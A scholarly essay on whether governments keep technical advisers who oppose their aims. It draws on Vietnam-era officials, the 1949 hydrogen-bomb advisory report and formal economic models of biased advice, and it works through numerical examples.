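# Whether governments keep the technical advisers who serve their aims

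## The claim, and what else could explain the same record

Governments depend on technical advice that their own officials often cannot check. Since the Second World War, the United States has put scientists on standing committees, cleared them to read secret files, paid for their laboratories and asked them whether its weapons would work. *Scientists as Policy Advisers* (Gianos, 1974) treated such work as a routine part of making policy. AI companies now do something similar when they brief officials and sell models to defence agencies. People who do this work often defend it by saying that it lets them steer what the government does. The opposing claim is that governments keep only the advisers who help them do what they already want.

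In this section, the patron is the government, agency or official who pays for technical work and decides whose advice to hear. The opposing claim has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that patrons tend to favour advisers who agree with them. The strong form is that lasting access requires agreement, so an adviser who keeps opposing the patron's aims will eventually lose access. The weak form is hard to doubt, and in some formal models of advice it follows as a theorem, but it could be true even if many dissenters served for decades. A handful of advisers who opposed their patron on something important and stayed for years would refute the strong form. It is easy to argue for the weak form and then conclude that nobody who disagrees with a government should bother advising it, which only the strong form would support.

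The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel came close to the strong form of the claim in *Responsibilities of Science Advisors in a Democracy*, a chapter of their book *Advice and Dissent* (1974). They wrote that officials expect advisers to be loyal and to abide quietly by final decisions, or else to "get off the team", and that an adviser who goes public knows he may be giving up his future access. But the offence they describe is public dissent, before the legislature, the press or the courts. An adviser who argues against a policy in private, loses, and then stays quiet has not broken this rule. So if Primack and von Hippel are right, an adviser must be discreet to keep his access but need not agree with the policy.

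### Access and influence

Access is a regular chance to advise the people who decide, whether through a post, a clearance, a contract or meetings. Influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the advice. A person can have either without the other. In an invented example, an air ministry plans to buy 200 interceptor missiles. An engineer on its advisory board, who sees the minister every month, tells him that cheap decoys will fool the missile, but he still orders 200. Another engineer, who has no clearance and has never met the minister, publishes the same calculation in a journal. A member of the parliamentary budget committee reads it, and the committee cuts the order to 50 as a result.

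Another board member might have recommended buying 200 all along. Until the committee stepped in, he would have seen the ministry follow his advice exactly, though he had no more influence on the minister than his colleague did. Advisers look powerful when the government agrees with them, which is one reason to distrust their own accounts of what they achieved on the board.

The best-known real case of access without influence is George Ball, who opposed the American war in Vietnam as Undersecretary of State under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson and stayed in office until the autumn of 1966. According to American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007), he warned Kennedy that the United States would have 300,000 men in the paddies within five years, and Kennedy told him that he was "crazier than Hell". James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House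 from 1961 to 1966, wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that Ball's colleagues later turned him into the in-house devil's advocate. In Thomson's account, they asked him from time to time to speak his piece, everyone felt better, and the escalation went on.

Ball's case is awkward for the strong form of the claim, because he kept his access through years of disagreement on the most important question before the government. It also offers no encouragement to anyone hoping to steer policy from the inside. Yet Thomson allowed that matters might have got worse faster had Ball kept silent or left earlier. Nobody can check this, because calendars and appointment lists record only access, and judging influence requires a comparison with a decision that nobody took.

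### What the patron is paying for

Both forms of the claim assume that the patron wants advice. The sociologist Chandra Mukerji questioned that assumption in *A Fragile Power* (1989), a study of American oceanographers who depended on government grants. She looked at two research programmes. The Department of Energy funded one, on whether the ocean floor could hold nuclear waste, and the National Science Foundation funded the other, on hot springs on the seabed. Mukerji argued that the state pays for such research mainly because it wants the scientists, though most scientists believe it wants the findings. The scientists form a reserve, rather like the Army or Navy reserves, which the government keeps in training and can call on when needed. In the meantime, officials use scientific ideas and the scientists' prestige to make policies look sound.

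Her argument depends on scientists' autonomy. Scientists who looked like employees could not lend the state authority, so the state has a reason to let them control the content of their research. The scientists take this control as proof of their independence, but they still depend on the state for money. Dickson's 1990 review of *A Fragile Power* summed up her picture of grant-funded research as an "elite form of workfare", in which the topic matters less to the state than the existence of the workforce.

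Mukerji's thesis is often used to support the strong form of the claim, but it also partly counts against it, because a patron who wants to borrow advisers' authority cannot simply appoint only loyalists. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that advisers have to help a government reach its goals to be useful, but the more they do so, the more they give up the neutrality on which their authority rests. In The Conversation's *History shows that stacking federal science advisory committees doesn't work*, a scientist with 35 years on federal panels predicted that panels of like-minded advocates would quickly lose their credibility. This is one participant's forecast, but the risk of losing credibility gives a patron a motive to keep some dissenters. Thomson saw the White House act on that motive when it gave its internal doubters the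 job of calming critics of the war, on the theory that doubters would be most convincing. One of his senior colleagues, himself a doubter, spent three quarters of his working days on it.

Dickson, an oceanographer at the Scripps Institution in California, agreed with parts of the book and objected to others. He found it hardest to accept that Mukerji wrote about "the state" as if it were one thing. It consists of groups of people with their own agendas, who conflict as often as they cooperate, and scientists have helped to define the role they play. The objection matters a great deal for the claim about access. If the state were a single patron, an adviser who fell out with it would have nowhere to go. With several patrons, an adviser can lose the Air Force's support and keep the Navy's, or lose the White House's and still be heard in Congress. A historian who follows only one of those relationships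 will misread the adviser's career.

Later work on the same field partly supports Dickson. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes followed the US Navy's funding of oceanography through the Cold War. Jouvenet (2022), in *L'océan sous surveillance*, points out that her oceanographers are not much like reservists. The Navy wanted particular results, such as measurements of the temperature and salinity that govern how sound travels under water, and it dropped projects it no longer considered useful, even when the scientists insisted on their intellectual value. According to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* (2022), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Oreskes concludes that who was using whom varied with the period and the scientist. Neither book tests the claim directly, because funding research differs from taking advice on policy, but both establish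 that a patron can shape a whole field without dismissing anybody.

### Five routes to the same record

If a historian finds in an agency's files that nearly all of its long-serving advisers agreed with it, at least five processes could have produced that record.

The claim is about selection, in which a government appoints, keeps or drops advisers according to how far their advice agrees with its aims. Thomson saw pessimistic specialists on Vietnam replaced by "can-do guys", whom he called loyal and energetic fixers "unsoured by expertise".

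In adaptation, advisers change or withhold their advice to keep their access. Thomson called this the "effectiveness" trap, in which an official stays silent on today's issue so that colleagues will still listen to him on the next one, which is always more important. Selection encourages adaptation, and this complicates any count of dismissals. Diplomats who had reported frankly from China in the 1940s later faced attacks from Senate committees, and the memory still inhibited reports from Saigon in the 1960s. A patron who has made an example of one adviser may not need to do it again, so dismissals can be rare even when the effect on advice is very strong.

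With persuasion, the agreement is real because the adviser has changed the patron's mind. Primack and von Hippel thought this sometimes happened. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, another chapter of their book, describes the advisory system as a good way to bring new ideas into government. The patron can also change the adviser's beliefs. Jouvenet reports Oreskes's finding that decades of work for the Navy led oceanographers to adopt much of its outlook. Those scientists had come to believe the advice they gave, rather than adjusting it to keep their funding. In the files, such a conversion looks the same as independent agreement unless someone has established when the beliefs were formed.

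Shared belief means that patron and adviser reached the same conclusion by living through the same events or reading the same evidence, without either influencing the other. Kennedy's new officials, for example, already half-accepted the 1950s picture of an expansionist China when they took office, and no one had to choose them for it. The political scientist Etel Solingen expected a "happy convergence" between states and scientists where the two largely agree and the scientists enjoy free inquiry and a comfortable living. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff 2005) quotes this prediction, then describes how badly relations had soured by the 2004 American election.

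Finally, an adviser may be indispensable. The patron then keeps the adviser because nobody else can supply the skill or the product, and any agreement between them is incidental. Primack and von Hippel noted that officials in highly technical areas often cannot trust their own judgement and need outsiders who know more. This protection may be temporary. Gianos cites the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, who suspected that scientists had owed their apparent power to a period when officials felt unsure of themselves, and that officials would turn to other groups as priorities shifted.

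As long as everyone agrees, these processes are close to indistinguishable. They come apart when an adviser dissents.

| Process | What happens when an adviser dissents | What to look for in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The patron drops or sidelines the adviser and brings in someone closer to its own view | Dissenters lose access more often than equally skilled colleagues who agreed |
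| Adaptation | Little dissent reaches the patron; the adviser softens it or saves it until after leaving | Diaries, letters and memoirs more critical than the official advice |
| Persuasion | The patron may change its mind, and the adviser stays | Advice that came before the patron's position |
| Shared belief | Nothing follows for access; the two sides have read new evidence differently | Both sides held the view before they had dealings with each other |
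| Indispensability | The adviser stays until a substitute turns up | Access that ends when a rival supplier arrives, whenever the dissent began |

Real cases mix these explanations. A weapons designer may share the patron's fear of an enemy, keep quiet about a doubt, and be the only person who understands the device. It is therefore useful to ask how much of the record in a particular case is left for selection to explain after accounting for the other four.

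### Why the advisers who lasted are poor evidence

Agreement between long-serving advisers and their patrons is not enough to show that the patrons dropped dissenters, partly because most of the advisers may have agreed from the start. Suppose that 80 of 100 advisers agree with their patron and 20 do not. If the patron ignores their opinions and keeps half of them at random, on average 40 who agree and 10 who do not will remain, so 80 per cent of the survivors agree. If the patron instead keeps half of those who agree and a quarter of those who do not, 40 and 5 will remain, and about 89 per cent of the survivors agree. Most survivors agree in both cases, so someone who sees only the survivors cannot tell whether the patron选 dropped dissenters without knowing who was there at the start.

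*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly this kind of reasoning can fail, using an example from economic development. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, found that all of them repressed or co-opted their labour movements, and concluded that this helped them grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, more repressive countries tended to grow faster, and repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In the wider sample of developing countries, it accounted for only 7 per cent and the slope was slightly negative, as many slow-growing countries had also repressed their workers. Geddes concluded that the fast-growing cases had provided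 no evidence for the original idea, but added that so simple a test could not prove it false.

The same mistake can be made with advisers who lost their posts. A collection of famous scientists who opposed a weapon and then lost their posts will show that dissent precedes downfall, because they were chosen for that history. It leaves out scientists who dissented and kept working, because they are less memorable.

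Even a complete list of everyone now serving would not solve the problem. Waldner and Smith argue in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that a data set covering every existing country still gives misleading results if the cause under study also affects which countries survive. Likewise, if both agreement and unusual skill help advisers stay, the dissenters who remain will tend to be unusually skilled, and anyone comparing them with their agreeable colleagues may wrongly conclude that dissent does a career no harm.

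A fair test therefore has to start with advisers who dissented, and record when they did so, on what, and whether in private or in public. It needs a comparison group, ideally colleagues of similar standing who advised the same patron at the same time and agreed with it. It also needs a record of the decision that followed, the adviser's later access, and any hearing the adviser got from another patron. The test also has to establish why advisers left. Gianos observed that not all scientists who serve in government like it and many choose to leave, and on a membership list a resignation out of boredom looks much like a quiet dismissal. Thomson noticed that specialists also lost their place, whatever their opinions, when an issue grew more sensitive and moved up to senior generalists, who shut them out.

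Much of the American material that comes close to this standard concerns nuclear weapons. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 as a civilian agency to take over the wartime bomb programme and develop atomic energy, and the General Advisory Committee was its panel of outside scientists and engineers. President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in the White House in November 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first Sputnik satellite, and President Nixon abolished it in 1973. The AI cases are newer and fewer, but one of them, Anthropic's refusal in 2026 of terms that the Pentagon wanted, has a rough comparison group in the rival developers who were selling to the Pentagon.

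## Formal models of how a decision-maker chooses advisers

Vanity or a need for political cover would explain why officials prefer advisers who agree with them. Economists and political scientists have used formal models to ask whether a patron with neither motive, who wanted only to decide well, would still prefer such advisers. In these models, a patron faces a choice with an uncertain outcome, an adviser knows something relevant, and the patron must decide how far to believe the advice. In some, the patron also chooses whom to consult. The models cannot establish what any government does, but they can show how much favouritism would arise without those motives, and when a sensible patron would keep an adviser who disagrees.

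### Why a rational patron may prefer an ally

The political scientist Randall Calvert set out the basic argument in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). He assumed that the patron maximises its expected payoff and that advice is imperfect, and found that under certain reasonable conditions the patron should practise selective exposure, which means consulting sources that share its leanings. Cognitive theories of decision-making assume this habit, but Calvert derived it from rational choice, without supposing that friendly advice is easier to get or more pleasant to hear.

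Calvert's argument depends on the fact that advice is worth having only if it might change the decision. The following example uses invented figures and is not his. A good project is worth 1 to the patron, a bad one is worth −1, and refusing a project is worth 0. The patron can consult one of three advisers. A neutral adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the project is good or bad. A favourable adviser says "go" to 98 per cent of good projects and 50 per cent of bad ones. An opposed adviser says "stop" to 98 per cent of bad projects and 50 per cent of good ones.

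Suppose the patron faces 1,000 projects and thinks each has a 0.7 chance of being good, so he expects 700 good projects and 300 bad ones. Without advice, the patron approves them all, gaining 700 and losing 300, for a net gain of 0.40 per project. The neutral adviser says "go" to 560 of the good projects and 60 of the bad ones, and approving those yields a net gain of 500. The other 140 good projects and 240 bad ones are marked "stop". Approving them would lose 100, so the patron refuses them and averages 0.50 per project overall. The same steps give the other results.

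| Adviser | Marked "go" | Marked "stop" | Patron's response to "stop" | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 560 good, 60 bad | 140 good, 240 bad | Refuses | 0.50 |
| Favourable | 686 good, 150 bad | 14 good, 150 bad | Refuses | 0.536 |
| Opposed | 350 good, 6 bad | 350 good, 294 bad | Goes ahead anyway | 0.40 |

The opposed adviser flags nearly every bad project, but also flags so many good ones that most of the projects marked "stop" are good. The patron therefore does better to approve them anyway, and gets 0.40, the same as without advice. The favourable adviser fails to flag half the bad projects but is still the best of the three, because a patron who expects most projects to be good loses more by refusing good ones than by approving a few extra bad ones.

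This changes when the patron has no leaning. With 500 good projects and 500 bad ones, approving everything yields an average payoff of zero. The neutral adviser recommends 400 good projects and 100 bad ones, for an average of 0.30. The favourable adviser recommends 490 good and 250 bad, and the opposed adviser 250 good and 10 bad, for an average of 0.24 each. The patron now heeds every warning, including the opposed adviser's, and does best with the neutral adviser.

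With these figures, the favourable adviser is more useful to the patron than the neutral one once the patron's prior, its initial estimate of the probability that a project is good, exceeds 0.625. Above 0.8, the patron ignores the neutral adviser's warnings. At a prior of 0.9, the neutral adviser would mark 180 good projects and 80 bad ones "stop" out of every 1,000, so the patron would override the warning. The favourable adviser would mark only 18 good projects and 50 bad ones "stop", so the patron would listen. As the patron becomes more confident that a project is good, an adviser's views must therefore be closer to the patron's to affect its decision.

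Which adviser is most useful depends on the patron's prior. A patron with a prior of 0.3 would get 0.136 from the opposed adviser, 0.10 from the neutral one and nothing from the favourable one, whose "go" would no longer persuade it. The ally is worth consulting only because it will sometimes object, so a flatterer would add little. If the ally warned about only 5 per cent of bad projects instead of half, its "stop" would cover 14 good projects and 15 bad ones, and the patron would average 0.401, barely more than with no adviser.

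Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, rebuilt Calvert's argument for advisers with every shade of opinion, who choose what to report in their own interest. In their model the project is worth *p* + *θ* to the patron and *a* + *θ* to the adviser. The letters *p* and *a* stand for their known leanings, and *θ* is a common element that only the adviser observes, equally likely to fall anywhere between −*t* and *t*. An adviser who expects to be believed says "go" whenever *a* + *θ* is positive. The patron's expected payoff is then

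[*p*(*t* + *a*) + ½(*t*² − *a*²)] / 2*t*

which is highest when *a* equals *p*, so that the best adviser shares the patron's leaning exactly. If *a* falls below 2*p* − *t*, the patron ignores the adviser. To take invented values, with *t* at 10 and *p* at 4 the patron expects 4 without advice, 4.5 from an adviser with no leaning and 4.9 from one who shares its own. An adviser with a leaning below −2 adds nothing. A mild opponent, at −1, still adds a little.

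Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, tested a similar idea in a laboratory. Subjects could consult one of two sources with opposite biases. Each source reported the truth if it knew it and otherwise gave the answer it favoured. A rational subject should choose the source that leans towards the subject's own prior, unless the other is sufficiently more reliable. Subjects did choose the like-minded source more often when the two were equally reliable. They had no careers to protect and no loyalty to reward, so some preference for agreement can arise without those motives.

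These results support the weak form of the claim about access. In the example, a historian reading the files would find an ally who endorsed 84 per cent of projects and whose advice the patron always took, and a critic whom the patron overruled 644 times in 1,000. The patron chose its adviser in order to hear bad news, but the files would make it look as if it did not want to hear any. Calvert's logic also gives the patron no reason to dismiss an ally who has just said "stop", because the patron selects people for their known leanings before they speak. The strong form of the claim needs a further step, in which an adviser loses something by giving a warning.

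### The weight of an ally's warning

The patron in the example has a prior of 0.7 that the project is good, which leaves a 30 per cent chance that it is bad. The favourable adviser says "stop" to half of bad projects and 2 per cent of good ones, so this warning is 25 times as likely if the project is bad. After hearing it, the patron should raise the chance of a bad project to 91 per cent. The neutral adviser's warning is four times as likely if the project is bad, and raises the chance to 63 per cent. The opposed adviser's warning is just under twice as likely if the project is bad, and raises the chance to 46 per cent, which is still too low for the patron to stop the project. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, made the same point about foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

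This account can be tested. If patrons reason this way, a warning from a trusted supporter of a policy should change the decision more often than one from a habitual critic. If governments listen only to advice that suits them, neither warning should have much effect.

Archives would be a poor test of whether officials respond differently to a warning from an ally than to one from a critic. Allies may speak up only when the evidence is overwhelming, and that evidence might have changed the decision whoever presented it. They may also wait until the patron is already wavering. A cleaner test would give officials the same warning and evidence, attributed to a supporter for some and to a critic for others. A historian can approximate this by looking for decisions on which allies and critics raised the same objection at about the same time, as long as the search includes allies whom the patron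 ignored.

A critic's approval should carry extra weight for the same reason. In the example, a "go" from the opposed adviser raises the chance that the project is good from 70 to 98 per cent. The patron was going ahead anyway, so this information has no value to the patron, but it could be very valuable to a doubtful legislature.

### How honest advisers come to conform

The advisers in the example say "go" and "stop" at fixed rates, regardless of how this affects their careers. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) examines what happens when a worker's pay depends on a supervisor's opinion. Robin Hanson describes the set-up in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to know some number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and has a rough estimate of it. A worker can get a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge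 the worker's effort only by how close the worker's estimate is to the boss's own.

Incentive pay can distort a worker's report when she can find out what her boss thinks. For example, an engineer's tests might give a missile a range of 900 kilometres when she has gathered that the director expects 700. If she is paid according to how close her figure is to the director's own estimate, she gains by reporting something in between. The director then gets a figure based partly on his own guess instead of the independent one he wanted. The urge to conform comes from the pay meant to make the engineer work, not from anyone's dislike of bad news. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up such incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the urge to conform is likely to lead firms to centralise more of their decisions.

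Hanson objected that a boss in this position should hide his opinion until the last moment, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. He suggested that they might be displaying dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who see disagreement among subordinates as a sign of a bad manager. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) challenged the theory on different grounds in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They showed that a well-designed contract, which they called an integrity contract, can get the worker both to make an effort and to tell the truth, so rewarding effort doesn't have to lead to conformity.

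That rebuttal has less force in government, where an adviser's main reward is often the next appointment and no contract spells out how to earn it. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that the real problem lies in government, because firms that run on flattery lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Block was writing in a journal of the free-market Austrian school, and organizations can discover mistakes without going bankrupt. But his point about feedback fits Hanson's account, in which the boss judges advice against his own opinion because he has no better measure. By that logic, advisers would conform less to the boss's opinion on whether a warhead will explode, which a test can settle, than on whether it will deter an enemy.

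Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) reached a more troubling result, because its honest adviser is unpaid and wants exactly what the patron wants. One of its examples is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism and did not want to seem so. In the model, the patron cannot tell an honest adviser from a biased one who always pushes in the same direction. The adviser receives imperfect evidence and makes a recommendation, the patron acts, and everyone then sees what the right course was. The patron revises its opinion of the adviser before they face a new decision.

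To put invented numbers on the Cuban case, suppose the patron thinks the analyst is equally likely to be honest or biased towards engagement. Either kind of analyst receives evidence that is right 75 per cent of the time. An honest analyst reports it faithfully. A biased one recommends engagement whenever the evidence favours it, and half the time when it does not. If engagement is the right policy, an honest analyst will recommend it 75 per cent of the time and a biased one 87.5 per cent. So if the analyst recommends engagement and turns out to be right, the patron's estimate of the chance that she is honest falls from 50 to 46 per cent. If she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 29 per cent. If she advises holding firm, it rises to 67 per cent, whether she is right or wrong.

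An analyst who cares about the country has a reason to lie, because if the patron comes to think her biased, it will discount her advice on later questions, some of which may matter more. Morris proved that if the later decision is important enough compared with the present one, the adviser's recommendation conveys no information. The patron knows that even an unbiased adviser would give the answer that protects her reputation. The same reasoning underlies Thomson's "effectiveness" trap, in which officials kept quiet about one issue to preserve their influence on later ones. Morris showed that advisers with no personal ambition can fall into it too.

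In the model, advisers lean away from whatever bias the patron suspects, which does not necessarily mean leaning towards the patron's policy. A physicist has a reason to endorse a doubtful weapon if officials suspect him of pacifism, and to criticise it if they suspect him of serving a contractor's interests. Tracking reputations also benefits the patron, because a biased adviser may moderate her advice to look honest, and the patron may learn who is biased. Morris found that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of candour, depending on the circumstances.

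Morris's result also depends on soft evidence, meaning expert judgement that an adviser cannot prove. If the adviser could show afterwards what evidence she had, concern for her reputation could keep her truthful. She could also stay honest if the patron feared bias in both directions equally, at least in the simple version of the model, where the evidence can point only one way or the other. The patrons in Calvert's and Morris's models both draw sensible inferences, but only Calvert's knows where the adviser stands. A known supporter of a policy can therefore warn against it and be believed, while the same warning from a newcomer may only confirm the patron's suspicion that she is biased.

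Advisers may also shade their recommendations to get a project approved. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who ranks the possible projects as the patron does but gives no weight to what the patron would gain by rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the patron, the adviser favours projects that are easier to defend, even when another project would be better for both of them. In all three of these models, advisers adapt to the patron even though they may share the patron's aims.

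### Reasons to keep an adviser who disagrees

In the case for choosing allies as advisers, the adviser's knowledge is fixed. In Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), the adviser chooses how much effort to put into finding evidence, and the decision-maker cannot observe that effort. The two have the same goal but start with different estimates of the facts, and each knows the other's estimate. If the adviser finds evidence, he can show it or hide it, but he cannot forge it.

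If an adviser's effort in looking for evidence were fixed, the patron would want one who shared its opinion, because any other adviser would sometimes hide evidence against his own view. When the adviser chooses how much effort to make, disagreement gives him two reasons to work harder. An adviser who thinks the patron is wrong expects evidence to change its mind, so he has more to gain from finding some. He also has more to lose from reporting nothing, because the patron will suspect him of hiding something and move further from his view.

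A small calculation shows the first advantage. Suppose the patron's best estimate of the right level for some policy is 0, the adviser's is 2, and the loss equals the square of the error. If both give new evidence the same weight as their prior estimates, each moves halfway towards the evidence. Their disagreement then shrinks from 2 to 1, and the loss that the adviser attributes to it falls from 4 to 1. An adviser who already agreed with the patron would gain from the reduced uncertainty, but not this additional 3.

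Che and Kartik proved that some difference of opinion between decision-maker and adviser is always better for the decision-maker than none, because a slight difference brings extra effort and very little concealment. The proof does not cover every strong dissenter, but the decision-maker can tolerate more disagreement when the evidence is more conclusive. If a test would settle the question, any dissenter will work harder than a like-minded adviser to get the result, and will disclose it. The decision-maker also has to keep the power to decide, since an adviser who can decide alone has nobody to persuade.

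Che and Kartik's result concerns advisers who disagree with the patron about facts. An adviser whose aims differ from the patron's does not expect evidence to persuade the patron, so he has less reason to look for it, and a slight difference in aims need not benefit the patron. By this reasoning, an official has more reason to keep a physicist who doubts that a bomb will work than one who thinks building it would be wrong. The claim about access concerns agreement with the patron's aims, so much of it is consistent with Che and Kartik's result.

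Letterie and Swank also give a patron a motive to tolerate an adviser with different aims. In the second half of their paper, the patron needs parliament's approval, and the median member, who casts the deciding vote, initially opposes the project. Everyone knows the adviser's leaning. In the earlier example, parliament infers from a "go" that the common element *θ* averages 3 if the adviser shares the patron's leaning of 4, and 5 if the adviser has no leaning. The second endorsement will therefore persuade members whom the first would not. As parliament becomes more hostile, the patron does best with an adviser whose position is closer to parliament's, even though that adviser will sometimes reject a project the patron wants. The model thus derives the previous section's point about borrowed authority from the patron's own interest.

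*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader's choice between loyalty and skill. The leader has some information and can consult one or two advisers, at a small cost for each. The more loyal adviser wants a policy closer to the leader's ideal but is less well informed than the other. In a variation, the loyal adviser's weakness is instead that his information tends to repeat what the leader already knows, and the results are much the same.

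An adviser whose aims differ from the leader's will still tell the truth if a lie would move policy too far. In the model, policy is a number between 0 and 1, and the adviser can report only "high" or "low". Suppose he wants policy 0.11 higher than the leader does. If the leader has only her own information and his report, a false "high" raises policy by 0.25. That overshoots his preferred level by 0.14, which is worse for him than falling 0.11 short, so he reports honestly. If the leader also has a truthful report from a second, equally informed adviser, each report affects policy less, and the lie raises it by only 0.20. That overshoots his preferred level by only 0.09, so he prefers to lie. Under these conditions, an adviser consulted alone is honest if his aims differ from the leader's by no more than 0.125, but adding a second adviser lowers that limit to 0.10.

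The pattern is the same when the ally is less well informed, although the limits shift. The leader consults both advisers when their aims are close enough to hers. As the expert's aims move away from hers, she eventually can't get the truth from both, and she drops the ally because the expert knows more. She drops the expert and brings the ally back only when the expert's aims are so far from hers that he would not be honest even as her sole adviser. If advisers can mix truthful and false reports, there is also a range in which she keeps both and the ally is only partly reliable. Greater disagreement with the expert can therefore lead her to drop the loyal ally first and keep the expert as her only adviser.

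The strong form of the claim does not allow for an adviser whose aims differ from the leader's, though he keeps his place only because the difference is limited and he knows more than his rival. If the leader is unsure of the expert's aims, she may consult him alone at first, then consult the rival as well once she is more confident that the expert shares her aims. Migrow and colleagues suggest that a new leader might start with the experienced staff she inherits and add loyalists as she learns to trust that staff.

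Migrow and colleagues illustrate the theory with three cases. Barack Obama kept Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defence secretary, although the two administrations differed over Iraq, which fits a moderate gap in aims. Jimmy Carter distrusted Washington and relied on associates from Georgia with no experience of national politics, which fits a large gap. Boris Johnson gave a central role to Dominic Cummings, an ally from the Brexit campaign, and they argue that Johnson would have done better without him. These cases do little to confirm the theory, because nobody measured the gaps beforehand. If the gap is inferred from the appointment, so that keeping an expert implies a moderate gap, dropping one implies a large gap, and doing neither counts as a mistake, then no appointment could count against the theory.

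### What the models leave out

All of these models have a single patron. Letterie and Swank include a parliament but assume that only the patron can consult an adviser, whereas real legislatures can hire their own. In the worked example, the opposed adviser was useless to a patron with a prior of 0.7 and the best choice for one with a prior of 0.3. If a ministry held the higher estimate and a legislative committee the lower one, the committee ought to call the adviser whom the ministry ignored. The critic would then still be heard, even though each patron selected for agreement.

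The advisers in these models also speak only to the patron, or to the patron and parliament together, and then the patron decides. None of them can go to the newspapers after losing an argument in private. Yet under the rules as Primack and von Hippel described them, advisers lose their places for going public. A patron might exclude somebody whose private advice it valued because it expected him to publish that advice. It might also keep a critic on a committee because he would do more damage outside. The models cannot distinguish either motive from a dislike of what the adviser recommends.

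In these models, the decision-maker wants to learn something from the adviser. In Letterie and Swank's model, the decision-maker also wants to convince others, but the adviser's report must still be informative. An official who has already decided and needs only a signature would choose the flatterer, who was worth almost nothing in the worked example, over an ally who might object.

Finally, these advisers have power only through what they report. Che and Kartik's adviser can be lazy, but none of them can take a necessary skill elsewhere or refuse to supply a product. In Migrow and colleagues' model, an expert whose aims are too far from the leader's is worthless to her, however much he knows, because she cannot believe him. A weapons designer whose aims are just as far from the leader's may still be indispensable. Such power can also count against an adviser. Migrow and colleagues contrast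 their leader, whose position is secure, with the dictators in a model by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, who appoint loyal but less competent people because they fear that a capable adviser will betray them.

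## Careers of scientists who opposed weapons programmes

Over a weekend in October 1949, eight scientists and engineers advised the US government not to rush into building a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman decided to go ahead. All eight signed the same advice on the same day, before anyone knew what Truman would do, so a historian can trace all their careers from that date, including those of the advisers who are now mostly forgotten.

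### The October 1949 report

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether the American programme was adequate, and in particular whether to make an all-out effort to build the "Super". In this bomb, a fission explosion like the one that destroyed Hiroshima would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. The other members were the Nobel Prize-winning physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi; James Conant and Lee DuBridge, the presidents of Harvard and Caltech; Oliver Buckley, the head of Bell Telephone Laboratories; the engineer Hartley Rowe; the metallurgist Cyril Smith; and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe and missed the committee's meeting on these questions.

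The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report by asking for more nuclear capacity. It was not satisfied with the scale of the country's fissile material production and recommended urgent studies of new plants, a project to build neutron-producing reactors, and greater efforts to make atomic weapons usable on the battlefield. It gave the Super a better than even chance of success within five years, given an imaginative and concerted effort, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once ignition was solved, the bomb's power would be limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry. It argued that nobody could use such a weapon against military installations alone, so using it would go much further than the atomic bomb towards exterminating civilians. No member would endorse developing it with high priority.

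The advisers disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb, and attached two annexes to their report. Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley and Oppenheimer signed the majority annex, which advised that the bomb should never be produced. They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide, that American restraint could set an example, and that if the Russians did build one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their position was more conditional. They wanted the President to invite other countries to join a pledge against developing it, and the Commission understood them to favour renunciation only if the Soviet Union made the same pledge.

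The Commission split three to two. Its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, in which he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and, if that failed and the defence establishment agreed, to build the bomb. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss also argued that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy.

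Truman referred the question to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence, and met them on 31 January 1950. By Lilienthal's account, the meeting took seven minutes, and Truman's main question was whether the Russians could build the bomb. In his public announcement, the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman presented the decision as a continuation of work on all forms of atomic weapons. In a little narrower letter to Lilienthal, catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he told the Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible, and to agree with the Department of Defense on the scale and pace of the work. He also ordered a review of American strategy, which produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a plan for the Cold War.

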